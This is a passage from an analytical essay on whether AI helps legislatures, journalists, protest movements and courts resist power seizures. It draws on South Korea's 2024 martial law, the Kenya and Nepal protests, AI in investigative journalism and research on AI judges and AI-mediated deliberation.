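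Nineteen months later, the government was still developing the system. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of a speech by the cabinet's secretary-general, says that the government aims to give officials and legislators access in 2027. The 70 percent was still a target, with no measured saving to compare it with. A government white paper from January 2026 ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. Its approach keeps human decision-makers "at every critical point", according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026).

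Even if the system meets its target, that will be weak evidence about whether AI helps a legislature restrain a leader, because a cabinet office runs it. The government updated 90 percent of federal legislation while the system was still in development, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). A government that faces little opposition can rewrite its laws quickly without AI, and better drafting tools would mainly help it do so again.

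### Unable or unwilling

O'Keefe and colleagues repeat a well-known remark that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", and add that partisanship drives its members more than any shared wish to defend its powers. This is one reason they expect AI to favor the executive. They leave open whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft a bill with support from both parties. It probably could when the parties disagree only about wording, but the president's party is often better off without a deal.

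A legislature that can't act quickly therefore has a different problem from one that doesn't want to act. Faster tools could help only if members would eventually vote against the leader given unlimited time. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which problem a legislature has, because an unwilling majority can always blame a lack of time. In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly acted within hours to stop a power seizure, but three days later it failed to impeach the president responsible.

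### Seoul, December 3 and 4, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on December 3, accusing the opposition, which controlled the Assembly, of paralyzing the government. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* gives the time as 10:23 p.m., while *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) says 10:27. From 11 p.m. the military banned all political activity, including votes in the Assembly. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members asks, as Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* explains. With 300 members, that meant 151 votes.

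The main opposition party called for an emergency session at 10:40. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, arrived at 10:56, found police vehicles blocking the gate and climbed over the wall, according to The Korea Daily's *Fence-hopping Assembly speaker springs into action after declaration of martial law*. Wi Sung-lac, a 70-year-old opposition member, put on a face mask and a hunter's cap and had his driver pick him up at a 7-Eleven, according to To Vima's *The Six Hours of Chaos That Dragged South Korea Into Martial Law* (2024). By about 11:15, members were streaming to the Assembly, hoping enough of them could get past the police to hold a vote, Newsday (2024) reported.

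Helicopters carrying special forces arrived at about 11:40. Aides blocked the entrance with desks, chairs and trash cans, but at 12:39 a.m. soldiers broke a window and entered the main building, according to The Asia Business Daily's *This is my workplace!*. Some members never got into the building. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag everyone out because there did not yet seem to be enough members for a vote, according to the translation of the verdict in The Korea Herald's *Special Note*.

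Members in the chamber shouted at Woo to hurry, but he insisted on following the correct procedure so that Yoon, a former chief prosecutor, could not dismiss the vote on a technicality. The session began at 1:01, and by 1:03 all 190 members present had voted to lift martial law, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. If soldiers had removed forty of them, the rest could not have passed the motion. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's own party.

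Soldiers soon began to withdraw, but Yoon did not agree to lift martial law until 4:29 a.m. His cabinet had to approve the decision, and officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of finding a quorum of ministers so early.

### What AI could have changed that night

The table shows how long each stage took and what each side might have done with good AI.

| Stage | Approximate time | What AI could have saved the Assembly | What AI could have done for Yoon |
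|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration to the call for a session | 15 minutes | Most of it, by alerting every member at once | Send members false messages about the session |
| Call to the start of the session | 140 minutes | A few minutes, by suggesting routes and preparing the motion | Track members and plan the helicopter flights |
| Vote | 2 minutes | Almost nothing | Find technical faults in the procedure |
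| Vote to delivery of the resolution to the defense ministry | 75 minutes | Nearly all of it | Draft reasons to ignore the resolution |
| Delivery to Yoon's announcement | 135 minutes | Almost nothing, since Yoon had to decide | Draft a new justification for martial law |

The first three stages decided the outcome and together took a little over two and a half hours. Saving 15 minutes with AI would have made the Assembly only about 1.1 times as fast. Even that estimate is high, because many members had seen the announcement on television and didn't need an alert. The slow delivery of the resolution mattered little, because soldiers had begun leaving more than an hour before the ministry received it at 2:16.

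Yoon had more time to gain, because people kept delaying his side. The helicopters needed permission to enter Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody clearly explained the flight's purpose. Won says the refusals delayed them by 40 minutes. The radio transcript in *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows a wait of 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11. Won dates the first refusal to 10:46, before the crews began preparing for takeoff, so the 40 minutes may include time on the ground. An account in The Asia Business Daily instead attributes the delay to a unit that neglected its preparations because it assumed the deployment would not go ahead.

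After dropping off the first soldiers, the helicopters went back for more, and the second group landed at 1:14, about twelve minutes after the vote. Even that gap may have been important, because if the flights had been twelve minutes earlier, the second group would have landed as members were voting.

Software that cleared every flight labeled an emergency mission would have let the helicopters through at once, while software that rejected any flight without a stated purpose might have held them longer than a colonel under pressure from his superiors would. An army decides which kind to use long before a crisis.

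AI could also have helped Yoon's side prepare. Pilots repeatedly had to check their remaining fuel, one crew forgot its flight log, and soldiers were slow to board for the second trip. Kang and Kim attribute the poor preparation to the suddenness of the declaration. Plotters who want to surprise their opponents can't brief every crew in advance, but with AI a few of them could work out the fuel and loading plans themselves and give them to the crews at the last minute.

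Finding people might have been easier still. The defense minister wanted the locations of 14 people, including Woo and the party leaders, so that soldiers could arrest them if necessary. The military's counterintelligence commander asked the deputy head of the intelligence service for help, but he gave none. Software with access to phone records and street cameras could have found many of the 14 without his cooperation, and it might have recognized Wi even disguised in a hunter's cap.

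AI would have had less effect on the soldiers' hesitation. According to The Korea Times (2024), about 40 of the 200 soldiers from the Capital Defense Command entered the Assembly grounds, but none got into the main building. Their commander asked subordinates whether they could carry out Yoon's order to remove the members, and they told him they could hardly get in. He did not repeat the order. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

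Officers' hesitation also helped the legislature after the vote. The indictment of the defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, says he asked whether troops could go to the National Election Commission instead and was told that it would be difficult (The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"*). A better plan would not have made his officers more willing. Yoon had none of the loyal military robots that Forethought warns about, which could have removed that obstacle.

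### The president's party stays away

On December 7, the opposition tried to impeach Yoon. It needed 200 votes and had 192 seats, but only three members of Yoon's party voted, so the Assembly scrapped the motion without counting the ballots, Michigan Public reported. Eighteen members of the party had voted against martial law three days earlier, but most of the party stayed away from a vote that could lose it the presidency. Faster drafting would not have brought those members back.

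A week later, the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, according to Michigan Public's *South Korea's parliament votes to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2024). At least 12 of the 204 votes must have come from outside the opposition parties. Members may not resubmit a rejected bill in the same session, so the opposition brought the second motion in a new one. But its shortage of votes had been a bigger obstacle than that rule. A second vote on December 8 would probably have failed too, because members needed time to change their minds.

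AI might shorten that kind of delay indirectly. Schneier and Sanders describe tools that help legislators gather and summarize what constituents think. A member who learned overnight that most local voters wanted the president gone might abandon him sooner. But a member in a loyal district could learn from the same tool that it was safe to stay away.

Party leadership affects willingness too. The 18 members who voted against martial law did so at the urging of their party's leader, Han Dong-hoon. If a party gave all its members an AI assistant that followed the leader's instructions, a leader like Han could use it to quickly organize a rebellion against the president, and a leader loyal to the president could use it to suppress one just as fast.

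### Voting from outside the building

The Assembly spent most of the time before the vote getting members into the chamber. Remote voting could save much of that time without any AI. Several parliaments, including the European Parliament, introduced it during the COVID-19 pandemic. If South Korean members could have voted from home, and had taken half an hour after the 10:40 call to log in, prove their identity and vote, they could have lifted martial law by 11:10. That is almost two hours sooner than they did, and half an hour before the first helicopters landed. The opposition would still have had enough votes even if 41 of its 192 members had failed to connect.

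A president could try to prevent a remote vote by shutting down the network. Members can climb a wall when police block the gate, but they may have no way around a nationwide internet outage. A telephone or satellite backup would help, but the president might block that too, so the Assembly would still need a way to vote in person.

A legislature voting remotely would also need to know who was voting, since AI can imitate a member's face and voice. A secure device and a video call with colleagues would make impersonation harder, but a real member could still be voting under threat from a soldier off camera. In the chamber, members can see one another and object if soldiers interfere.

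Even a secure remote vote might not have persuaded the people who had to obey it. Yoon justified martial law partly by alleging election fraud, and he sent troops to inspect the election commission's computers. He could easily have claimed that hackers had faked the vote, and a commander looking for a reason to keep following orders might have welcomed that claim. Woo worried about giving Yoon a technicality even with 190 members in the room.

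Meeting in person also made the seizure harder to carry out. Thousands of people gathered outside the Assembly, and soldiers had to push past aides in front of cameras. If members had stayed home, soldiers could have occupied an empty building, and police could have searched for members one at a time with no crowd to stop them.

Remote voting could also help a leader with a loyal majority pass an emergency law at midnight, before opponents had time to read it or gather outside. A safer rule would allow it only for votes to end emergency powers, and only when members can't reach the chamber. Members stopped by police at the gate could then vote by video from the street, and their votes would count with those cast inside.

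Six South Korean parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, so members would not have to reach the chamber to end it. After Yoon's former party filibustered, Woo announced in May 2026 that the amendment would not go to a vote, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. The Assembly still needs 151 votes to end martial law against a president's wishes.

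## Journalists and opposition movements: exposure and mobilization

Reporters can publish and citizens can march without waiting for a quorum, a vote or a hearing date, and many of their AI tools cost no more than a subscription. If AI lets any defenders keep up with a power seizure, it should be these two groups. Reporters mostly help with detection, by finding out what a leader is doing and proving it. Opposition movements can help with enforcement, because a crowd outside parliament may change which orders soldiers and officials are willing to carry out.

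### Searching three million pages

Reporters often have more material than they can review. In WAN-IFRA's *Divining data* (2025), a member of The New York Times's AI team says that colleagues bring the team tens of thousands of documents or hundreds of hours of video. Older software could find a word on a typed page, but newer AI can also read handwriting and find documents about bribes even if they never use the word "bribe".

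AI helps with other steps too. The Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate a diary that a shooter had written in imitation Cyrillic, then asked language experts to check the result, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a review of 44 studies, describes how BuzzFeed News found secret surveillance planes by training a model to spot unusual flight paths, such as repeated circling over one place. The Decoder's *Data2Story turns a CSV file into a verified interactive news article* describes a tool, built by researchers at Oxford and Stanford, that turns a data table into an interactive article and links every statement to its evidence.

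AI can save journalists a lot of time and money when the data are already public. In the Reuters Institute's *From weeks of work to days*, a journalist describes using AI to rebuild two data projects, including a map of overcrowding in Italian prisons. The journalist split the job into about twenty tasks and wrote none of the map by hand. The same work would once have required a team, a budget and several months.

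Investigations of secret material have sped up less. The US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, contain about three million pages. The New York Times built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about them with cited leads "in mere minutes", according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. But The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files* reports that two weeks after the main release in early 2026, about 24 of the newspaper's journalists had reviewed only about 3 percent of the material. At that pace they would need well over a year to finish.

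Reporters don't need to review every file, but a search finds only what someone thinks to look for. Kirsten Danis, an editor at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that the hard part was finding "the unknowns". Her team knew the files were coming, so it had listed about 30 names and a set of questions in advance. Reporters who receive leaked plans for a power seizure are unlikely to get that much warning.

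The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents for its investigation of how American companies helped build China's surveillance system. The investigation still took three years. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* (Kang, 2025) describes interviews with more than 100 sources, many afraid for their families. AI improved a lot during that time, so a similar project might go faster now, but frightened officials would probably take just as long to decide whether to trust a reporter.

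The Damascus Dossier, an investigation of torture and killing under Syria's former president Bashar al-Assad, took less time. Its reporters used software to process leaked photographs, which also limited how many of the images people had to look at, according to GIJN. The leak contained more than 134,000 files, and journalists at more than two dozen organizations spent over eight months organizing them, consulting experts and interviewing families, according to ICIJ. The data team counted detainee numbers by hand to work out how many bodies the photographs showed, and found more than 10,200 (ICIJ, *Inside the Damascus Dossier*).

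### Checking what the software found

In early 2025, DOGE and the news organization ProPublica both gave a language model a long list of grants. DOGE used the answers without checking them against the applications. ProPublica was examining 3,400 science grants that Senator Ted Cruz had called "woke". Its reporters found that he had apparently listed a study of mint plants because the application contained the words "diversify" and "female". Ornstein, a managing editor there, says staff confirmed every detail before publication and called all the people and agencies they named.

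Equally good AI may help a leader's officials more than the journalists investigating them. An official who doesn't mind making mistakes can act on a model's answers the same afternoon. If a newspaper does that and an answer is wrong, it may lose a libel case, and the leader can cite the error to discredit its later stories.

Checking a claim in leaked files takes time because the evidence often lies outside them. An email may mention a meeting, but a reporter has to find out whether it took place, perhaps from flight logs. George Zornick, an editor at The Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that anyone reporting a link to Epstein must be very precise about the nature of the relationship. AI can search the logs and flag a sentence that claims more than the evidence supports. But editors and lawyers have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to defend in court, and the person accused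 needs time to reply.

Protecting sources also slows the work. A whistleblower took classified files out of China and passed them to the Associated Press through an intermediary, and neither agreed to be named. Reporters who upload such files to a commercial AI service create another copy that a government could demand or steal. ProPublica avoided this with sensitive recordings of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, by running open-source AI on systems it controlled. This is safer but requires technical skills that many small newsrooms lack.

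Some newsrooms also have fewer people to check leads. The Washington Post won a 2026 Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the Trump administration's overhaul of federal agencies, but it has cut a third of its staff. The Associated Press has offered buyouts to more than 120 journalists (Associated Press, *AP, Washington Post, Reuters and Minnesota Star Tribune among Pulitzer winners*, 2026). If AI produces ten times as many leads for fewer reporters, they will take longer to get to each one.

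Faster reading can still help a lot against a gradual seizure of power. Suppose an investigation takes sixteen weeks, ten for reading and six for checking. If AI cuts the reading to half a week, the story appears after six and a half weeks, about 2.5 times as fast. If the leader takes a new step every two months, the story would now come out before the next step instead of after it. In a coup, everyone already knows something has happened, and reporters have only hours to establish which claims about it are true.

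### Kenya's chatbots

In June 2024, Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised taxes. On June 13, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi announced Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that answered questions about the bill (Citizen Digital, *This Kenyan-made ChatGPT tool answers your questions about the 2024 Finance Bill*, 2024). He later added a parliamentary committee's report to the chatbot, so that people didn't have to read 300 pages to learn what a tax on fuel might cost them. Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, collected corruption allegations against any official a user named. Activists also used ChatGPT to turn legal language into short WhatsApp messages.

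Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) overstates AI's role when it calls the movement a "digital insurrection powered by artificial intelligence". Much of what it describes needed only phones and social media. Volunteers explained the bill in TikTok videos in several local languages. Protesters circulated legislators' phone numbers, and some legislators received so many calls that their phone batteries ran out in under 15 minutes. When mobile data slowed by nearly 40 percent in three cities on June 25, organizers used Zello, a walkie-talkie app, to warn each other about tear gas.

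Protesters stormed parliament that day. President William Ruto announced on June 26 that he would not sign the bill, according to Teachers Updates, a Kenyan news site. His announcement came just thirteen days after Onkundi released his chatbot, but the timing doesn't show that the chatbot caused his decision. More than 50 people died in the unrest, and Ruto had much stronger reasons to back down than a well-informed public.

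### Nepal in forty-eight hours

Nepal's uprising the following year was even faster and used less AI. On September 4, 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people were already angry about corruption, and TikTok, which remained available, was full of videos contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with the poverty of ordinary people. At 9:35 p.m. on September 7, organizers opened a server on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to coordinate a protest the next morning.

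Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* reconstructs the night from the server's messages. Users advised each other to wear school uniforms, built a website in under two hours and wrote a manual assigning jobs such as medic and legal contact. They designed banners with a code linking to the server, so news photographs would advertise it. At 9:59 a.m. a user reported more than 2,000 people at the meeting point, and the crowd kept growing.

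Police opened fire that afternoon, and 19 young people died. Footage of the shooting spread, and much larger and more varied crowds came out the next day. They burned the parliament building, the Supreme Court and the government's main offices. Prime Minister Khadga Prasad Oli resigned on September 9, less than 48 hours after the server opened.

AI contributed an image of Nepal's flag with a cartoon pirate skull on it. AI might have shortened the work on the website and the manual, but most people would still have slept until morning. Other software mattered more. Virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, let people reach blocked sites. On September 8, people downloaded Bitchat, which passes messages between nearby phones without the internet, 48,721 times.

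AI played a slightly larger part after Oli resigned, when the army chief asked the protesters to suggest an interim leader. Members of the Discord server asked ChatGPT to compare candidates, and its answer leaned toward Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The members chose her by vote after hours of debate, although Charter 97's *The Times* (2025), which summarizes a British newspaper's report, says that AI chose her. Karki received 3,833 of 7,713 votes, just under half, and Nepal's president appointed her by September 12, as OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025) reported.

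Neither country is a good test of resistance to a power seizure. Kenyans were protesting a tax bill, and Nepalis brought down an elected government that had restricted speech and then shot protesters. The speed of mobilization in Nepal was also dangerous. At 12:33 p.m. on the first day, a moderator told everyone to fall back, but the crowd had already passed the barricades, and users reported gunfire eight minutes later. A movement that can gather a crowd overnight may not be able to disperse it. A leader trying to seize power could also use the same methods to send supporters against a parliament or a court.

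### Why people wait for one another

The night before Nepal's protest, two users on an online server were trying to work out whether other people would come. At 11:27 p.m., one complained that only 217 people were online and wrote, "We need at least thousands." The other replied that 217 was decent for a platform most people didn't use, and predicted a turnout of about 2,000. They weren't discussing corruption, which everyone on the server already knew about.

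Opposition movements face a coordination problem because people's willingness to protest can depend on how many others they expect to join. Suppose ten thousand people want a president gone, but each will march only if at least two thousand others do, because police can easily arrest fifty marchers but not two thousand. If they all expect three thousand people to march, all ten thousand will. If they all expect a small crowd, they will all stay home, however much they know about the president's crimes.

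A chatbot does little to change those beliefs, because it talks to one person at a time. A thousand Kenyans could each learn from Finance Bill GPT that a tax would hurt them without learning that the other 999 knew it too. A public hashtag lets them see that others know. An analysis of 25 million posts about the Kenyan protests found that only 2.8 percent were original and almost 90 percent were retweets. Most of those retweets added little information, but each one showed readers that another person was on their side.

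AI may make such signals less convincing. If one operator can run ten thousand realistic accounts, a trending hashtag no longer shows that ten thousand people care. In 2024, supporters of Kenya's government were already using suspicious accounts to promote rival hashtags, often posting identical text within minutes. People may then trust only signals that are hard to fake, such as a colleague's in-person promise to come or a crowd they can see from the window, and these spread more slowly than a hashtag.

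Software could help by collecting conditional pledges. People would pledge to march if five thousand others did, and the program would announce the protest only after it had enough pledges, so nobody would have to go first. But this needs very little AI, and the organizers would have to prove that the pledges came from real people without creating a list that the police could seize.

### Surveillance, propaganda and fakes

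Police can prevent a crowd most easily before it forms. The Chinese systems that Kang and colleagues investigated combine texts, calls, payments, flights and electricity use to pick out people the police consider suspicious. In Xinjiang, a region in western China, software from a company called Landasoft tracked and graded nearly the entire Uyghur population during a campaign of mass detention. Landasoft's staff said they had copied IBM's software, and IBM says it complied with all laws. Police also tracked down and questioned some of the investigation's reporters. According to the investigation's Pulitzer citation, such tools have since returned to the United States for "secret new uses by the U.S. Border Patrol" (The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dake Kang, Garance Burke, Byron Tau, Aniruddha Ghosal and Yael Grauer*).

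Identifying organizers early is especially harmful to a protest because many people wait to see whether others will come. Arresting 217 people the night before is easier than facing thousands the next day, and it frightens those who are still waiting. Nepal's organizers used false names, but anyone could read their messages. An analyst with good AI could have sorted all the messages overnight and found the people writing the plans.

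Governments can also act against their critics without sophisticated tools. Human rights monitors in Kenya have documented at least 82 abductions and similar abuses of government critics. Police charged the software engineer Rose Njeri over a tool that automatically emailed objections to parliament's finance committee. One developer responded with a panic button that can send a protester's location to trusted contacts, such as friends and lawyers, within seconds. Those contacts still have to persuade whoever is holding the protester to release them.

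A government can use propaganda to break up a movement without arresting anybody. Rozenshtein points to GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents, reported in August 2025, describe a system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies. He imagines an American president using something similar during a scandal in 2027. In his scenario, a parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while a neighbor who cares about civil liberties reads that it violates due process. The messages could do damage even if they persuaded neither reader, because the neighbors would no longer know whether they had heard about the same scandal.

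Fakes cause another delay. As journalists worked through the Epstein files, people were sharing what Danis called "absolute AI-generated fakes" alongside real emails. Zornick's team checked circulating screenshots by looking for the originals in the official archive. A video of soldiers entering a parliament has no official original to check against, so reporters must compare it with other recordings, find witnesses and identify the place. Someone can make a convincing fake in minutes, and the checking may take hours.

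Once people know that fakes are common, officials can also dismiss true reports as fake. If a president tried to rally the public by video call today, as Erdoğan did in 2016, the plotters could call it a fake and broadcast their own fake of the president surrendering. They would only need to create enough doubt to keep viewers indoors for another hour.

DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) reports that a network of pro-government accounts used images, probably made with AI, of protesters carrying Russian flags. The images didn't stop the protests. People in the streets could see which flags the crowd was carrying, so such fakes probably work best on people far away. The support of those people may still matter if a leader needs a region to stay calm while troops clear the capital.

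### Fewer people who can leak

AI can search leaked files only after someone has leaked them. The Associated Press needed a person to carry files out of China. The Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and Edward Snowden's documents on surveillance also became public because an employee decided to leak them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite both cases in their warning that AI officials would not leak.

Replacing staff with software removes the few people who would have leaked documents, as well as the people reporters typically need to confirm and explain a leak, such as a colleague who can verify it, a retired official who can explain an abbreviation or a secretary who remembers the meeting. If software did most of the work, a reporter might obtain a genuine file but find nobody who knows whether anyone acted on it.

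The remaining employees may also be easier to identify. While investigating the identity of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, The New York Times used AI to examine hundreds of thousands of posts. The newspaper found unusual habits of grammar and vocabulary that pointed to one suspect. A ministry could use the same method on an anonymous memo, with far fewer possible authors to compare. A whistleblower could ask AI to rewrite the memo in a neutral style, but would also need to hide that they had opened the file.

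Software leaves records, such as DOGE's spreadsheets, but the plaintiffs got those only through a court order, months after the grants had ended. A leak can reach a reporter before a government order takes effect. Engineers who maintain a government's AI could become important sources because each would know more than an ordinary clerk, but there would be few of them and their employer would watch them closely. Governments could also build AI systems that report abuses, though a leader planning a seizure would want to switch that function off.

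### What happens after exposure

In one case from the Epstein files, exposure led quickly to action. A BBC listener searching the files for initials and place names found an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, formerly Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a trade envoy. She tipped off the BBC and described her search on the radio on February 9, 2026. Later that month, British police arrested him on suspicion of misconduct in public office. She had moved faster than most newsrooms, but the arrest depended on police who were willing to investigate the king's brother.

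Nothing comparable followed automatically in China, where no independent court or freely elected legislature could act on what the Associated Press found. American reporters covered DOGE's cuts as they happened, but it still took more than a year to win back the humanities grants in court. In The Hill's *Democrats need to start using AI to help save democracy* (2025), a columnist urges the opposition to turn to AI because Congress and the courts are doing too little. But the column also says the threats to democracy "are already well-known". If so, AI that uncovers more of them will not help much, and the opposition would need it to persuade voters or organize strikes.

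Exposure can work without courts or legislatures when the leader depends on people who are free to withdraw their support. Ruto gave up his tax bill the day after protesters stormed parliament, but kept the presidency, and Kenya passed another finance bill in June 2025. Nepal's protesters removed a prime minister but could not appoint the next one. They chose a candidate in a vote on Discord, which had no legal force, so they needed the army chief to agree to talk to them and the president to appoint their choice. A leader who has already secured the army and packed the courts can let newspapers publish and wait for the protests to subside.

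Crowds often tire quickly. Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* notes that online attention after the 2012 Delhi gang rape lasted days or weeks, while lasting change depended on organized groups and legal reform. The preliminary injunction in the humanities case came almost four months after the cancellations, and few crowds will stay in a square that long. Movements therefore gain most from AI when a vote, ruling or election is close enough for people to keep working toward it.

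Nepalis had such a date, because the interim government scheduled an election for March 5, 2026. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) describes how young people who had made videos about politicians' children now made videos to win over their own parents and grandparents. Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, beat Oli in Oli's own constituency by almost 50,000 votes, and his party won in a landslide. The protesters had removed Oli in two days, and it took six more months to replace his government through an election.

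## Legitimacy and the limits of delegation

Nepal's protesters picked their candidate in an online vote, but Karki became prime minister only when the president appointed her. Decisions by courts and legislatures likewise bind people only if someone with the authority to make them does so. AI could probably write a ruling on the dismissed electoral commission in minutes, and a court that also let it issue the ruling would not have to wait for a judge. In the invented response with ten human days, this would save up to three days, two of attention and one for the officeholder's act, cutting the total from 11 days to as few as 8.

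People object to this for reasons that are easy to confuse:

- The law requires a human officeholder.
- People accept a decision less readily when a machine makes it.
- Deliberation has a value that a correct answer alone lacks.

Legislators could change the law, and the public might get used to AI judges. But if deliberation is valuable in itself, it would still be valuable even if AI never made a mistake.

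### What the law requires

South Korea's constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's members end martial law. A resolution passed by 151 AI models in December 2024 would have had no legal force, even if each model had faithfully represented a member. A court ruling that no judge had made would also have no legal force, and the president's lawyers would quickly challenge it on that ground.

Some scholars think the law should eventually allow AI judges. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it can regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions. Paar (2026) replies that accommodating AI judges would require radically rethinking what the judiciary is for in a democracy. A country could perhaps do that over a decade, but it would not have time to do it during a coup.

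Courts have also rejected automated decisions for the narrower reason that they were not adequately explained. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A federal court found a violation of due process because the contractor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or explained the result in her case. Software that gave clear reasons might have met that objection, but it still could not have replaced the judge who heard her complaint.

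### How people rate AI judges

People are more likely to accept a ruling if they think the procedure was fair, even when they lose. According to the research that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia review in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, they care especially about having a chance to speak and hearing the reasons for the decision. AI can take in a statement and produce reasons, but when the three researchers asked people about a consumer refund, a bail decision and a criminal sentence, participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges in all three.

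*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether adding a human would make algorithmic decisions seem fairer. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. They rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. Human review removed this difference overall, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The difference disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 264 people.

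The reasons given for a decision can matter more than whether a human or a machine made it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions by public authorities about daycare places, university admission and the relocation of refugees. Some decision letters were signed by an official, while others said the decision was fully automated. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the automated decisions about 0.42 points lower on average. The table gives the study's estimates for three kinds of explanation, in points above or below a human decision with no explanation.

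| Explanation in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The general rule and why it led to this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

People preferred a machine that explained the particular case to an official who explained nothing. For university admission, the gap between human and machine almost disappeared once the letter gave a specific reason. This suggests that when a judge rules aloud within hours in an emergency, AI could help turn the judge's reasons into a clear written explanation the same evening, so that officials and the public can read them before the president's supporters offer their own version.

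Some studies go further and find support for automated decisions. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an experiment in which 958 Dutch participants rated AI as more useful than human experts for important judicial decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports on an American study that found a general aversion to AI judges, but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. People who expect human judges to be biased against them may think they have less to lose by replacing them with AI. That could also explain why human review did less to reassure Black liberals in the other experiment.

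On balance, people seem to rate decisions by machines lower than decisions by humans, but a good explanation or a brief human review can often make up the difference. However, the experiments asked about ordinary decisions that participants did not have to obey. In a power seizure, the president would be telling millions of supporters that a machine had overruled the leader they elected. Even if most people accepted the ruling, the few commanders who had to carry it out might not.

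### The Habermas Machine

The value of deliberation is harder to test, since researchers can't compare a parliament's debate with the right answer. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

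Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other directly. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and one language model drafted many possible statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined these predictions as a ranked-choice election combines votes. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system revised it, and they ranked the new versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

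Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus but weren't professionals. People's positions also moved closer together. In one set of trials, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In a separate set, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not rise.

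This gives some support to the idea that working through a disagreement has an effect that information alone does not. An AI that predicted the final statement and declared it adopted would skip the process in which people changed their minds. But the trials had no group that received only a finished statement, so we can't tell how much the writing and criticizing contributed. Participants also reported that their view had stayed the same in 60 percent of rounds and had moved toward the group's in 30 percent.

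*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by the scholar Volpe that a system designed to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be steered toward agreement. A legislature can deliberate well and still split 110 to 80. Citizens learn from the losing side's speeches what they are giving up and who opposed the decision, which is especially useful if the majority is removing a check on a leader. A bland statement that everyone can endorse might hide this information.

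### Better text or faster agreement

The machine writes in seconds a statement that would take a human mediator several minutes. If a human took five minutes for each of the two drafts, a 15-minute round would last 25 minutes, so the machine would make the discussion about 1.7 times as fast. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that the gain is limited because participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save much more time, but the people represented would not have heard the arguments and might not feel bound by the result.

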